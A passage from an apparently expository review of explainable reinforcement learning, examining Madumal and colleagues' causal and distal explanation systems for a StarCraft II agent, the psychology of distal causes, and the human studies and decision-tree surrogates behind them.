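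This seems to conflict with Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), who found in *Selecting explanations from causal chains* that people tended to prefer the more recent cause in a chain of physical events. The results differ probably because they studied unfolding chains, in which the recent event is the normal result of the earlier one, so the earlier event adds little to the explanation. In an opportunity chain, the earlier event supplies something that the later one needed and that might easily have been missing. The 2010 results for human actions also agree with those of the icy-road study. When the remote cause was a human action, participants traced the outcome back through the recent physical cause to that action.

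Two explanations for this preference for human actions could both be right. In the 2010 study, people's preferences depended partly on whether they thought a cause was sufficient for the outcome. McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments with bad outcomes such as a forest fire. How far people thought society could control a kind of cause predicted their preferred explanation better than how much the cause raised the probability of the outcome, which generally failed to predict it. Laws and penalties can discourage people from starting fires but have no effect on lightning, so an explanation that names the arsonist is more useful for preventing future fires.

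The person's knowledge also matters. *Acting knowingly* (Hilton, McClure and Moir, 2016) examined cases in which a physical event gave someone the opportunity to bring about an outcome. Chomos reports that people saw the person's action as a more important cause when that person could foresee what would happen.

A deliberate action can also stop people from looking further back for a cause. In *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, Nagel and Stephan studied cases in which people know that one thing leads to another and then learn that the connection runs through somebody's intentional action. Participants could accept each link of the chain but reject the original cause as an explanation of the final effect, treating the action as an alternative explanation instead of a step in the same one. Madumal's group cites a later experiment by the same two researchers as evidence that distal causes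 are a significant part of how people understand an outcome. The two findings are compatible if people accept some remote causes and reject others, depending on what comes in between.

Chains with two human actions are less clear. Chomos asked 528 people about wrongdoing in a company where a top manager and a middle manager had both played a part. People usually put the most blame on the person closest to the wrongdoing, though the results varied widely, and blame depended most on whether each manager had a choice and could foresee the outcome. An older study that she reviews found instead that people blamed the first person more when the second person's action resulted from the first person's. Blame is different from explanation, but both require people to decide which part of the chain to focus on.

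These findings don't transfer easily to a game-playing agent. People tend to treat a program's moves as deliberate. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers described triangles and a circle moving around a screen as if the shapes had intentions and emotions. If every step in the chain looks like a deliberate action by the same agent, the icy-road result gives no reason to prefer a near cause to a remote one.

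The experiments suggest that people might trace an agent's harmful action back through the agent to the developers who chose its reward. Those developers are a distal cause in the psychologists' sense, and society can control their choice. An explanation that cites their choice would answer Dennett's "how come?", whereas both of Madumal's systems answer "what for?".

### Near-term and distal intentions

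"Distal" can also describe intentions, where it refers to the future. Miller describes an intention as a commitment to do or achieve something. A proximal intention is a near-term one that serves a more distal intention or a goal. Someone who buys flour in the morning to bake bread in the evening has a proximal intention to buy flour and a distal intention to bake.

The baking is in the future, but the intention to bake already exists in the morning, so it can be a cause of buying the flour. "I'm going to bake bread" is therefore a causal explanation even though it mentions a later action. It is still correct if the oven breaks and nobody bakes anything.

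People sometimes explain an action by more than its purpose. The psychologist Bertram Malle distinguishes the reasons for which someone acted from the "enabling factors" that let the action succeed, such as skill or the right conditions. In a study by John Leddo and colleagues, participants thought "Fred was hungry" was a more likely explanation for why Fred went to a restaurant than "Fred had money in his pocket", and that the two together were more likely still. The last judgment is a mistake about probability, since two things are never more likely to be true together than either is alone, but it suggests that people find an explanation more convincing if it contains both a goal and a precondition.

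McClure and Hilton found that people prefer the goal alone as an explanation of an ordinary action. Preconditions become more important when something prevents the action. For example, "He didn't have enough money" is a good explanation of why Fred didn't get a coffee.

### Agents that cite a goal, a condition or the next action

About ten years before Madumal's preprint, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, compared these kinds of answer for an artificial agent. Their belief-desire-intention agent cooked pancakes. Its behaviour formed a tree, with goals at the top, subgoals below them and actions at the bottom. The researchers used three methods to generate explanations from this tree:

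- cite the nearest goal above the action;
- cite the belief that made the action possible;
- cite the next goal or action.

Suppose the agent breaks an egg into a bowl. The three answers might be "I want to make batter", "I have an egg" and "I'm going to mix the ingredients". The third is an early version of what Madumal's group later called a distal explanation. The agent's explicit plan already contained the next step, so Broekens and colleagues didn't have to predict it.

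Thirty people took part, ten for each method. They rated how useful and natural the explanations were for 11 actions, then built their own explanations from parts of the tree. On average, citing the goal did slightly better than the other two methods, but the best method depended on the action. Citing the next goal worked better for three of the 11.

When people built their own explanations, every action seemed to need at least one more element besides the goal. This supports adding something to the goal, as Madumal's answer does, but gives less support to the particular element that Madumal's group added. For actions that follow each other in a fixed order, Broekens and colleagues suggest including the enabling condition, which comes before the action. If an agent builds a barracks and then trains marines, their guideline would suggest explaining the training with "I want an army, and I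 have a barracks", whereas a distal explanation would mention the coming attack.

With only ten people for each method and one simple domain, this is weak evidence against the forward-looking answer, and Broekens and colleagues present their guidelines as hypotheses. But it would have been useful for Madumal's project to compare adding an enabling condition with adding a next action, since an opportunity chain contains both.

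### How Madumal's group reversed the term

In an opportunity chain, A enables B and B causes C. For Hilton and Miller, A is the distal event because it is furthest from the outcome. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal's group uses the same chain but calls B the distal event. They acknowledge that psychologists use the term when looking backward from an event to its remote causes, while they use it when looking forward from what the agent is doing now.

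It's easiest to see the difference in a chain from the game. The agent builds a barracks, trains marines and then attacks. The answer depends on which action the person asks about:

| Action in question | Earlier causes in the chain | Distal action in Madumal's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Build barracks | None | Train marines |
| Train marines | Build barracks | Attack |
| Attack | Train marines (proximal), build barracks (distal) | None |

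Training marines is therefore the distal action for someone who asks about the barracks, and the proximal cause for someone who asks about the attack. Both usages make sense if the reader knows which action the question is about. Calling the later action "distal" is still a little odd, because it is the next step in the chain after the action being explained, although it may happen much later if the agent does other things in between.

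The chain also doesn't fit the pattern "A enables B, B causes C" neatly. Having marines doesn't cause an attack, because the agent still has to choose to attack. Each step enables the next until the attack, which destroys enemy units and is the first action that directly causes what the agent is trying to achieve.

Madumal's group illustrates the opportunity chain with an accident like the one in Hilton's experiments. Water from a storm the day before enables someone to slip on ice, and the slip causes the accident. If B is the distal event, then the slip is distal, although in the psychologists' terms it is proximal because it happened immediately before the accident. The forward-looking usage doesn't suit this example, because the person explaining the accident is looking back at it.

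An explainer can check whether a distal cause happened, but it has to predict a distal action, which is still in the future when the agent gives its explanation. Madumal's group makes this prediction with a neural network trained on the agent's past sequences of actions. Because A only enables B, the prediction can be wrong, for example if the agent loses its barracks before it trains anyone.

A later action can't cause an earlier one either, so an attack in five minutes doesn't make the agent train marines now. The cause has to exist already. It could be a plan to attack, or a high stored value for training marines, learned because attacks tended to follow and earn rewards during training. The person with the flour plans to make bread, so an explanation that mentions the bread refers to a real cause. An agent trained by model-free reinforcement learning may have nothing that corresponds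 to an intention to attack. As with task prediction, correctly predicting the attack doesn't show why the agent trained marines.

### The 240 explanations

Before designing the distal system, Madumal's group studied how people explain an agent's behaviour in their own words, and they gave the results as their reason for adding future actions.

They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided 30 of them evenly into three groups. All 30 watched agents play StarCraft II. The first group got no explanation of the agent's behaviour. The second got state-action explanations, which a 2009 method by Omar Khan and colleagues generates from the agent's state and action. The third got causal explanations from the earlier Melbourne system.

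Participants then saw new behaviour, predicted the agent's next action, and wrote an explanation of the agent in a text box on the same page. Each of the 30 participants did this eight times, which gave 240 explanations. The researchers excluded six people who wrote gibberish or very short answers, or whose response times looked suspicious. These six must have been in addition to the 30, since 240 explanations remained after they were excluded.

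The researchers broke the explanations into small pieces and coded each piece by the idea it contained, such as an action, a goal or a causal relationship. Actions and features of the game were the most common codes. The third most common was "temporal", which the researchers interpret as a reference to something the agent will do later. One participant wrote that the agent wants to "have barracks so that it can then train soldiers" for attacks. This is an opportunity chain, with training soldiers as the distal action.

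In the preprint's introduction, Madumal and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the explanations "predominantly" referred to a future action that depended on the current one. The third-place ranking of the "temporal" code doesn't show that. The code's definition is also broader, covering a reference to any temporal quality. In one example, a participant thinks the agent will train marines "right away" so that it has an army "quickly" and can attack. This explanation includes a dependent future action, but "right away" and "quickly" would meet the definition without one. The frequency of the code therefore doesn't show how many people described an opportunity chain.

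The task is a bigger problem. Participants had just predicted what the agent would do next and wrote their explanations on the same page, so someone who had predicted an attack would naturally write about the attack. One participant wrote that the army was in good health and would probably continue to attack, which reads more like a justification of a prediction than an explanation of something the agent had done. Madumal's group says the prediction task was only meant to make people think about the behaviour, but it probably also made them think about the future. In Hilton's studies, people explained events that were already over. This difference in tasks could account for much of the difference in how people answered.

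A third of the participants had also just read explanations from the Melbourne group's own causal system, which connects actions to later goals, and they may have copied the causal language the researchers were looking for. Copying can't explain all of it, because people who had seen no explanation or a state-action one also used causal relationships in their own explanations. Those two groups are better evidence that people think about an agent in causal terms without prompting.

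The researchers then compared their list of codes with 11 earlier methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents, and found that only their proposed system covered "temporal". That comparison seems too strict. The preprint's literature review notes that one of the 11 methods, by Yosuke Fukuchi and colleagues, generates explanations about the agent's future behaviour. That method should have counted under the broad definition of "temporal" that Madumal's group used for participants. The other methods lack a more specific feature, a causal chain connected to a later action that the current action makes possible.

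The study shows that some people explain an agent's action by what it allows the agent to do later, which was a reasonable basis for trying such explanations. To find out whether people prefer them, the researchers would have needed to ask about completed actions without a prediction task and count only explanations that named a later action and connected it to the current one.

### Distal explanations as a kind of causal explanation

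Miller uses "distal" to describe events, causes and intentions. His survey does not contrast distal explanations with causal ones or define them as a separate class. A distal cause is still a cause, so in Miller's terms an explanation that cites one is a causal explanation.

Madumal's group doesn't treat the two as alternatives either. They write that a distal explanation by itself would not be complete, and they take the agent's goals from the same kind of causal model they had used before. The two seem opposed because, in a later experiment with human participants, they called one condition "causal" and another "distal". The distal condition also gives causal information and adds a predicted action. The new system also finds the reasons for the agent's choice by a different method, so the predicted action is not the only difference between the conditions.

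## Causal explanations from an action influence model

The "causal" condition in that experiment used an older system that Madumal and colleagues had published in the AAAI proceedings. It answers "Why action A?" and "Why not action A?" questions about a trained agent, using a hand-drawn causal graph and equations learned while the agent trains.

### The simplified StarCraft II task

A full game of StarCraft II has far too many actions and variables for a hand-drawn graph, so the graph includes only four actions and nine variables. The agent can build a supply depot (which raises the limit on how many units it can have), build a barracks (where it trains soldiers), train a fighting unit, or attack. The variables are the numbers of workers ($W$), supply depots ($S$), barracks ($B$) and fighting units ($A_n$), the health ($A_h$) and location ($A_l$) of those units, the enemy's location ($E$),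 and the numbers of enemy units ($D_u$) and buildings ($D_b$) that the agent has destroyed.

Each arrow in the graph has an action as its label. There are 12 arrows:

| Action | Arrows start from | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot ($A_s$) | $W$ | $S$ |
| Build barracks ($A_b$) | $W$ | $B$ |
| Train unit ($A_m$) | $S$, $B$ | $A_n$ |
| Attack ($A_a$) | $A_n$, $A_h$, $A_l$, $E$ | $D_u$, $D_b$ |

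An arrow applies only when the agent takes the action on its label. For example, supply depots and barracks affect the number of fighting units, but only when the agent trains one.

The graph simplifies even this small task. The agent usually loses some of its own soldiers when it attacks, but no "attack" arrow leads to the number or health of its units.

### One equation for each variable and action

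An ordinary structural causal model has one equation for each endogenous variable. An action influence model has a separate equation for each action that affects the variable. Madumal and colleagues define the model as a pair $(S_a, \mathcal{F})$. The signature $S_a = (\mathcal{U}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{A})$ adds the agent's actions ($\mathcal{A}$) to the variables ($\mathcal{U}$ and $\mathcal{V}$) and their ranges ($\mathcal{R}$) from an ordinary structural causal model. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of equations, in which $F_{X.A}$ gives the effect on variable $X$ of taking action $A$. The number of fighting units after the agent trains one is therefore

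$$A_n = F_{A_n.A_m}(S, B)$$

The StarCraft graph needs five equations, one each for supply depots, barracks and fighting units, and two for the results of an attack. The other four variables have no incoming arrows, so their values come directly from the game. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes the same kind of model more generally, with an equation for every combination of action and variable, which would make 4 × 9 = 36 here. It also suggests thinking of the model as a set of ordinary structural causal models, one for each action.

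The definition treats nodes with no outgoing arrows as reward variables, which are the agent's goals. In the StarCraft graph these are destroyed units and destroyed buildings, and the agent does get rewards for both, so the definition is correct here. But it depends on how the modeller drew the graph, not on the reward function. If the modeller added a variable for minerals spent and drew no arrow out of it, the system would treat spending minerals as a goal.

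Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object to attaching arrows to actions at all. In a game where many units act at once, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy base appears whenever the units are destroying the base, since attacking is all they can do. A viewer can already see that by watching. This is a good reason not to use the model for the full game, but it matters less in the simplified task, where the agent chooses among four actions.

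### Answering "why?"

To answer a "why?" question, the system first sets every variable to its current value. Madumal's group calls this set of values the actual instantiation. In their example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 fighting units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It then builds a supply depot.

The system collects what the researchers call a complete explanans, which has three parts:

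- the head variables, which are those that the action's own arrows lead to ($S = 1$);
- the reward variables at the end of the chain ($D_u = 10$, $D_b = 7$);
- every variable in between ($A_n = 22$).

It finds these with a depth-first search, which follows one path of arrows to its end before going back to try the next.

In a large graph, a complete explanans could overwhelm the listener. The researchers therefore define a *minimally complete* explanation, which keeps only the head variables, the reward variables and the variables immediately before the rewards. If a chain ran from $X_1$ through $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$ to a reward, the explanation would leave out $X_2$ and $X_3$. They keep both ends of the chain because McClure and Hilton found that goals matter most in explaining ordinary actions. A reward is only a number, so the variables just before it describe the goal in terms people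 can understand. The head variable gives the short-term reason.

This shortening has no effect in the StarCraft graph. No chain has more than one variable between the head and the rewards, so the minimally complete explanation is the same as the complete one for all four actions. The human study therefore didn't test whether leaving out the middle of a chain helps people.

The answer to "Why attack?" is particularly thin. The arrows for attacking lead directly to destroyed units and buildings, so the immediate reason and the goal are the same.

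Answering a "why?" question doesn't use the learned equations, because every value comes from the current state of the game. For a given action, only these values can change between answers, and the example "causal" answers that Madumal's group print rarely include them. With that wording, a person who asked why the agent built a supply depot would get the same sentence whether the agent had one depot or ten.

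The chain also depends on later actions that are missing from the answer. Supply depots lead to destroyed buildings only if the agent goes on to train units and attack. The graph labels its arrows with both actions, but the explanation uses only the variables. The later distal explanation model adds one of these actions to the answer.

### Answering "why not?"

Suppose someone asks why the agent didn't build a barracks instead. The system now needs a second set of values, the *counterfactual instantiation*, to compare with the actual one. Madumal and colleagues describe it informally as the "optimal" conditions under which the agent would have chosen the other action. They give these values for the example:

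| Variable | Actual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Fighting units | 22 | 22 |
| Destroyed units | 10 | 10 |
| Destroyed buildings | 7 | 7 |

A *minimally complete contrastive explanation* keeps what differs between the two cases and adds the reward variables of the action that the agent took. Only the number of supply depots differs, so the result is

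$$([S = 1],\ [S = 3],\ [D_u = 10,\ D_b = 7])$$

A template turns this into the explanation that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The template loses most of the contrast. It replaces the numbers 1 and 3 with "more" and leaves out barracks, so the sentence would answer "Why build a supply depot?" equally well. The same result could have produced a better sentence, such as "The agent has one supply depot, and it would build a barracks if it had three." An example in an earlier version of the paper, from 2019, is closer to this. Madumal and colleagues ask why an agent that is training a marine doesn't build a barracks, and the answer begins with the fact that the agent has two barracks, which is optimal, so the listener learns what was wrong with the alternative.

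The sentence also leaves out the fighting units, because their number is the same in both columns. Someone new to the game won't know that supply depots help destroy buildings by allowing a bigger army.

### Two problems with the definitions

The formal definition of a contrastive explanation doesn't match its description in words. Let $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ be the explanation of the actual action and $\vec{Y} = \vec{y}$ the explanation of the alternative. The definition takes the largest set of variables $\vec{X}'$ from $\vec{X}$ for which

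$$(\vec{X}' = \vec{x}') \cap (\vec{Y}' = \vec{y}') \neq \emptyset$$

This requires the two sides to share at least one event. In its verbal description, however, Madumal's group says that the system explains only what is *different*, and that this corresponds to Miller's difference condition.

In the example, both sides contain $A_n = 22$, so they overlap. Adding $S = 1$ or anything else to the set doesn't remove the overlap. This means the largest set that meets the condition is the whole explanation, so the formula filters nothing out.

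In Miller's version of the condition, both sides contain the same variables and their intersection must be empty. This rules out the fighting units, which are 22 on both sides, as well as the destroyed units and buildings. Only the supply depots remain, with 1 on one side and 3 on the other, which matches the published result. The "not equal" sign is therefore probably a mistake.

Changing the sign doesn't completely fix the AAAI definition, because the definition takes its second set of variables from the explanation of the alternative action. When the alternative is building a barracks, that explanation contains barracks, fighting units and the two rewards, but no supply depots, so it can't provide $S = 3$. The 2019 version also had the wrong sign, but it used the same variables on both sides, as Miller does.

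It's harder to see where the 3 comes from. According to the formal definition of the counterfactual instantiation, variables before the alternative action keep their current values, and those after it get new values from the equations. Simulating "build barracks" should therefore change the number of barracks and possibly the variables after it. But in the published example, the number of barracks stays at 2, and the number of supply depots changes even though it doesn't come after barracks in the graph.

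The example does fit the informal description. If the agent already had the three supply depots it needs, it could move on to building barracks. The 3 would then come from the equation for building supply depots, applied to 12 workers. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* restates the definition more loosely, as values that could have come about under the alternative action. This removes the contradiction, but the definition no longer specifies how to calculate the values.

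### How much of Miller's account the system uses

The system closely follows one of Miller's four findings, that people want explanations to give causes rather than probabilities. Its answers contain no probabilities, even for attacks, whose results are uncertain.

The action influence model uses Miller's finding about contrast only for "why not?" questions. Someone who asks "Why build a supply depot?" gets the same causal chain whatever foil they have in mind. In a "why not?" question, the foil must be another of the agent's actions, so the user can't ask why the agent built a depot now rather than five minutes ago.

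The system also selects causes, as people do, but by their position in the graph. The people in Miller's survey tended to choose causes that were abnormal or unknown to the listener. Madumal and colleagues came closer to this in 2019 with a rule for choosing among explanations. The rule added up how far each explanation's variables were from their optimal values and picked the explanation with the largest total, on the theory that the most surprising facts are the most useful. This rule, which the AAAI version leaves out, would tend to pick explanations that mention fighting units, because the number of fighting units can easily be off by ten, unlike the number of supply depots.

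The system barely reflects Miller's finding that explanation is social. Madumal and colleagues define an explanation as the causes that the listener doesn't already know, but they assume no knowledge of what the listener knows, so the system can never omit a cause as already familiar. Participants in the human study could ask several questions about a clip, but the researchers had generated all the answers in advance, so a second answer couldn't build on the first. The researchers list tailoring explanations to the listener's knowledge as future work.

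### Learning the equations from replayed experience

The graph specifies which variables affect which, but not by how much. A program learns the amounts while the agent trains. At each time step it saves a record

$$e_t = (s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$$

containing the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws small random batches of these records and uses each one to update only the equations for the action in that record. A record of building a supply depot, for example, updates $F_{S.A_s}(W)$ and nothing else.

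This is ordinary regression, which fits a formula to past data. As a made-up example, suppose the agent built a supply depot on three occasions. It had 2 depots afterwards when it had 8 workers, 3 when it had 12, and 4 when it had 16. A straight line through these points gives $S = W/4$, which predicts 3 supply depots for 12 workers.

The made-up example shows that the word "optimal" overstates how good these predictions are. The equation gives the number of supply depots the agent typically had at that point, so it reflects the agent's habits as well as the rules of the game. The program also draws from all the saved records with equal probability, including those from early in training, when the agent played badly.

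Regression can't show whether the arrows are right either. It will fit an equation to any arrow someone draws, provided the two variables tend to change together. The numbers of workers and supply depots both grow during a game, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Zhang and colleagues include elapsed time in their causal models because, without it, events that merely happen at the same stage of a game can appear to be cause and effect. The StarCraft graph has no variable for time.

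The usual criticism of this system is that its graph must be drawn by hand. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the main shortcoming of both Melbourne systems, and Madumal and colleagues acknowledge the weakness. They argue that specifying the direction of each cause by hand is much easier than learning a full model of the environment, and that the arrows can be checked against data. That seems reasonable for nine variables in a familiar game. But they don't report such a check, and the graph is harder to draw for poorly understood tasks, where explanations would be most useful.

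### Predicting the agent's next action

The researchers checked the learned equations with the version of task prediction that needs no human participants. The model predicts the agent's next action in three steps:

1. Use each equation to predict the value of its variable.
2. Take the absolute difference between the prediction and the current value.
3. Find the equation with the largest difference, and predict the action that belongs to it.

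The idea is that the agent will act on the variable whose current value is furthest from what it should be. If the equations return the counterfactual values in the table above, the difference is 2 for supply depots and 0 for everything else, so the model predicts that the agent will build a supply depot, which it did.

The researchers call this an approximation, and it has some obvious flaws. Because the method uses absolute differences, having too many of something counts the same as having too few. If the agent had five supply depots and the equation predicted three, the difference of 2 would count in favour of building a sixth. The published method also doesn't put the variables on a common scale, so a small percentage error in the number of fighting units could outweigh a serious shortage of supply depots.

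The researchers tried three kinds of regression on the StarCraft task and on five standard test tasks for reinforcement learning, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They measured accuracy over 100 episodes after training.

| Task | Variables / actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 9 / 4 | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| CartPole | 4 / 2 | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
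| MountainCar | 3 / 3 | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
| LunarLander | 8 / 4 | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 14 / 4 | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |

The model was most accurate in StarCraft, at about 95%, and least accurate in BipedalWalker, at about 57%. The researchers attribute the StarCraft result to the game's clear causal structure. They say their model can't accurately handle continuous actions like those in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot whose joints can move by any amount. Neural networks were rarely worth the extra training time. In StarCraft they took 3.33 seconds to train, compared with 0.144 seconds for linear regression, and were less accurate.

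The 95% accuracy is well above the 25% expected from random guessing among four actions, but it's hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how often the agent took each action. If the agent mostly took one action, always predicting that action would also score well. It's also unclear whether the 95% applies to the agent that people watched in the human study. The accuracy table lists a StarCraft agent trained with an algorithm called A2C, whereas the agent in the study used Q-learning, according to the 2019 version of the paper.

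### The 120-person study

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 30 to each of four conditions:

- **No explanation.** Participants only watched the agent play.
- **Relevant variables.** Explanations followed a template from Khan and colleagues' method, such as "Action A is likely to increase variable P".
- **Causal.** Explanations came from the action influence model.
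- **Detailed causal.** Explanations came from a version of the model that split each action into smaller steps. Building a barracks, for example, became selecting a worker, choosing the type of building and choosing a position.

The paper abbreviates the detailed condition as "D", which is easy to misread because the group's next paper uses "D" for distal.

Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips and could ask as many "why?" and "why not?" questions as they liked. Each causal answer came with a picture of the relevant part of the graph. Participants rated the explanations after each clip. Next, they watched eight new 10-second clips and predicted the agent's next action from three options or answered "I don't know". Participants could explain four of these clips using a causal chain they had already seen, with different values. The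 other four required them to combine chains. Finally, participants rated their trust in the agent.

The maximum score was 16, with 2 points for each correct prediction. The researchers also rescored the test with no points for "I don't know", which normally earned 1. Halving the rescored means gives the average number of correct predictions:

| Condition | Mean score (out of 16) | Correct predictions (out of 8) |
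|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.45 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 5.05 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 4.47 |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 4.23 |

People who saw causal explanations got about 1.2 more predictions right than people who saw none. Giving no points for "I don't know" hardly changed the scores, because participants gave that answer only about six times in 960 predictions. Answering "I don't know" every time would score 8 points, and people who saw no explanations averaged only about half a point more.

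The four conditions differed significantly overall (p = 0.003). In pairwise tests, causal explanations did better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). The paper's text swaps these two p-values, but its table has them right. No other pair differed significantly. Detailed explanations fell between causal explanations (p = 0.735 for the difference) and no explanation (p = 0.097), so the study doesn't show that extra detail does any harm.

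The result is good evidence that the causal explanations as a whole helped people predict this agent, but it doesn't show which part of them helped. Unlike the relevant-variable template, causal explanations both name the agent's goal and follow a causal chain. If naming the goal is what helped, a single sentence about destroying enemy units and buildings might have worked just as well. People who asked more questions didn't score higher, but with 30 people in the causal condition, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

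The 2019 version also mentions that the explanations stayed on the screen during the prediction test, so participants could look up a similar case instead of relying on what they had learned. Looking up a case would have helped less on the four clips that required combining chains. Participants did slightly worse on those clips, but the paper doesn't break this result down by condition in its text or tables.

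Gyevnar and Towers (2025) discuss this kind of test in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and cite Madumal's study as an example. They favour measuring what people can do over asking for their opinions, and they note that next-action prediction is easy to run and score. However, agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so predicting one of them may be weak evidence that someone understands the longer plan. For long tasks, they suggest also asking people to identify the agent's goal or its next subgoal.

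### Satisfaction and trust

Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The table gives the average advantage of causal explanations over two of the other conditions:

| Quality | Compared with no explanation | Compared with relevant variables |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.71 (p = 0.061) | 0.87 (p = 0.012) |
| Sufficient detail | 0.75 (p = 0.039) | 1.01 (p = 0.002) |
| Satisfying | 0.63 (p = 0.082) | 0.74 (p = 0.029) |
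| Understanding | 0.33 (p = 0.497) | 0.40 (p = 0.316) |

People rated causal explanations significantly higher than relevant-variable explanations on everything except understanding, but significantly higher than no explanation only on sufficient detail. The advantage over relevant-variable explanations is larger in every row than the advantage over no explanation, so people rated relevant-variable explanations slightly lower than no explanation. Part of the causal system's success in these ratings therefore comes from the low ratings of the relevant-variable explanations.

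People who saw causal explanations predicted the agent better but didn't report significantly better understanding. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) found a similar gap. In that study, 100 people tried to identify the goals of agents playing Pacman, and their confidence and self-rated understanding were only weakly related to their accuracy. Gyevnar and Towers add that such ratings can depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them. The prediction scores are therefore the stronger evidence.

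The researchers also expected people who understood the agent better to trust it more. They asked whether participants felt confident in the agent and found it predictable, reliable and safe, but the answers did not differ significantly between conditions. They suggest that trust might take more interaction to develop, or that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If it did play badly, people who understood it better would have had good reason not to trust it more.

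## How the distal explanation model works

The causal system's equations estimate how an action changes the game, such as the number of barracks or soldiers. They can show why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the reason for a new design. The first version of the same preprint, *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues, 2020), gave the more practical reason that the equations were poor at predicting the agent's next action.

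The new system has four parts:

1. replay data, which record what the agent did in each state during training;
2. a decision tree that imitates the agent's policy;
3. the hand-drawn causal graph from the earlier system;
4. a recurrent neural network that predicts a later action.

The StarCraft graph still has nine variables and 12 labelled arrows, but the system now uses it as a filter. A reason from the tree or a prediction from the network gets into the explanation only if it lies on the right causal chain.

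### A tree that imitates the agent

Each replay record is a pair $e_t = (s_t, a_t)$ of a state and the action the agent took in it. The earlier system also saved the reward and the next state, because its equations had to model the effects of actions. The tree only has to map states to actions.

A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests, each of which compares one variable with a threshold. The tests lead to a leaf, which holds the predicted action. The published StarCraft tree has three tests and four leaves:

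| Fighting units | Barracks | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 2 or fewer | Build barracks |
| 5 or fewer | More than 2 | Build supply depot |
| 6 to 18 | Any number | Train marine |
| More than 18 | Any number | Attack |

This decision tree is a surrogate policy, a simpler model that the system uses in place of the agent's real policy to generate explanations. If the agent's own policy were already a decision tree, the system could use that instead. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) classifies the distal model as "intrinsic", meaning interpretable by itself. That label fits only when the agent's own policy is a tree. For any other agent, the method is what the paper calls "post hoc", since it explains one model by building a simpler one.

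Madumal and colleagues allow the tree no more leaves than the agent has actions. Without this limit, the tree could have so many tests that an explanation listing them would overwhelm the listener. A tree of yes/no tests has one test fewer than it has leaves, so four actions allow at most three tests. Two of the three tests in the StarCraft tree use the same variable, so explanations based on it can include only fighting units and barracks as reasons, not workers, supply depots, the soldiers' health or anyone's location.

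(The preprint also describes the tree as "depth limited", which is a different restriction. A tree that is four tests deep can have 16 leaves. The published tree has four, so it fits the limit on leaves.)

This limit is very tight compared with later work. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed trees of up to 1,024 leaves. A much smaller tree would have been enough for CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and the trees for another simple task, MountainCar, had at most 340 leaves. But in two complex tasks with simulated bodies, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, even the large trees earned much less reward than the agents they copied.

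The limit also doesn't guarantee that every action gets a leaf. The researchers write that the leaves will be the agent's set of actions, but a tree-learning program puts leaves wherever they most improve its predictions. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, warns that trees become biased if some classes dominate the data, and recommends balancing the data first. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a tree with 100 leaves, where one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and most of the smaller leaves predict a single different action. If a StarCraft agent spent most of its time attacking, two of the four leaves might predict an attack and one of the building actions might have no leaf, so the system would have no tests to cite for that action.

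A tree can also copy an agent accurately without being able to play the game. Suppose the StarCraft tree controlled a player who starts with no soldiers. It would build three barracks and then build supply depots forever, because it never trains a marine until it has six fighting units. The real agent must have trained its first six, so the tree gets those moves wrong, but six errors in a long game hardly affect its accuracy.

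*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) found the same gap in Atari games. A surrogate that matched 82.9% of an agent's choices in Ms. Pac-Man played poorly, while one that matched only 54.7% of an agent's choices in Road Runner played slightly better than that agent.

### Answering "why?"

To answer "Why build a supply depot?", the system collects the variables in the tests that lead to that action's leaf. It then keeps only those that are also on the action's causal chain, and adds the reward variables. Formally, the explanation is a pair $(\vec{R} = \vec{r},\ \vec{N} = \vec{n})$, where $\vec{R}$ contains the rewards and

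$$\vec{N} = \text{Chain}(a) \cap \text{Tests}(a)$$

$\text{Chain}(a)$ is the set of variables that come before the rewards on the causal chain of action $a$, and $\text{Tests}(a)$ is the set of variables the tree tests on the way to that action's leaf. Each variable has its current value.

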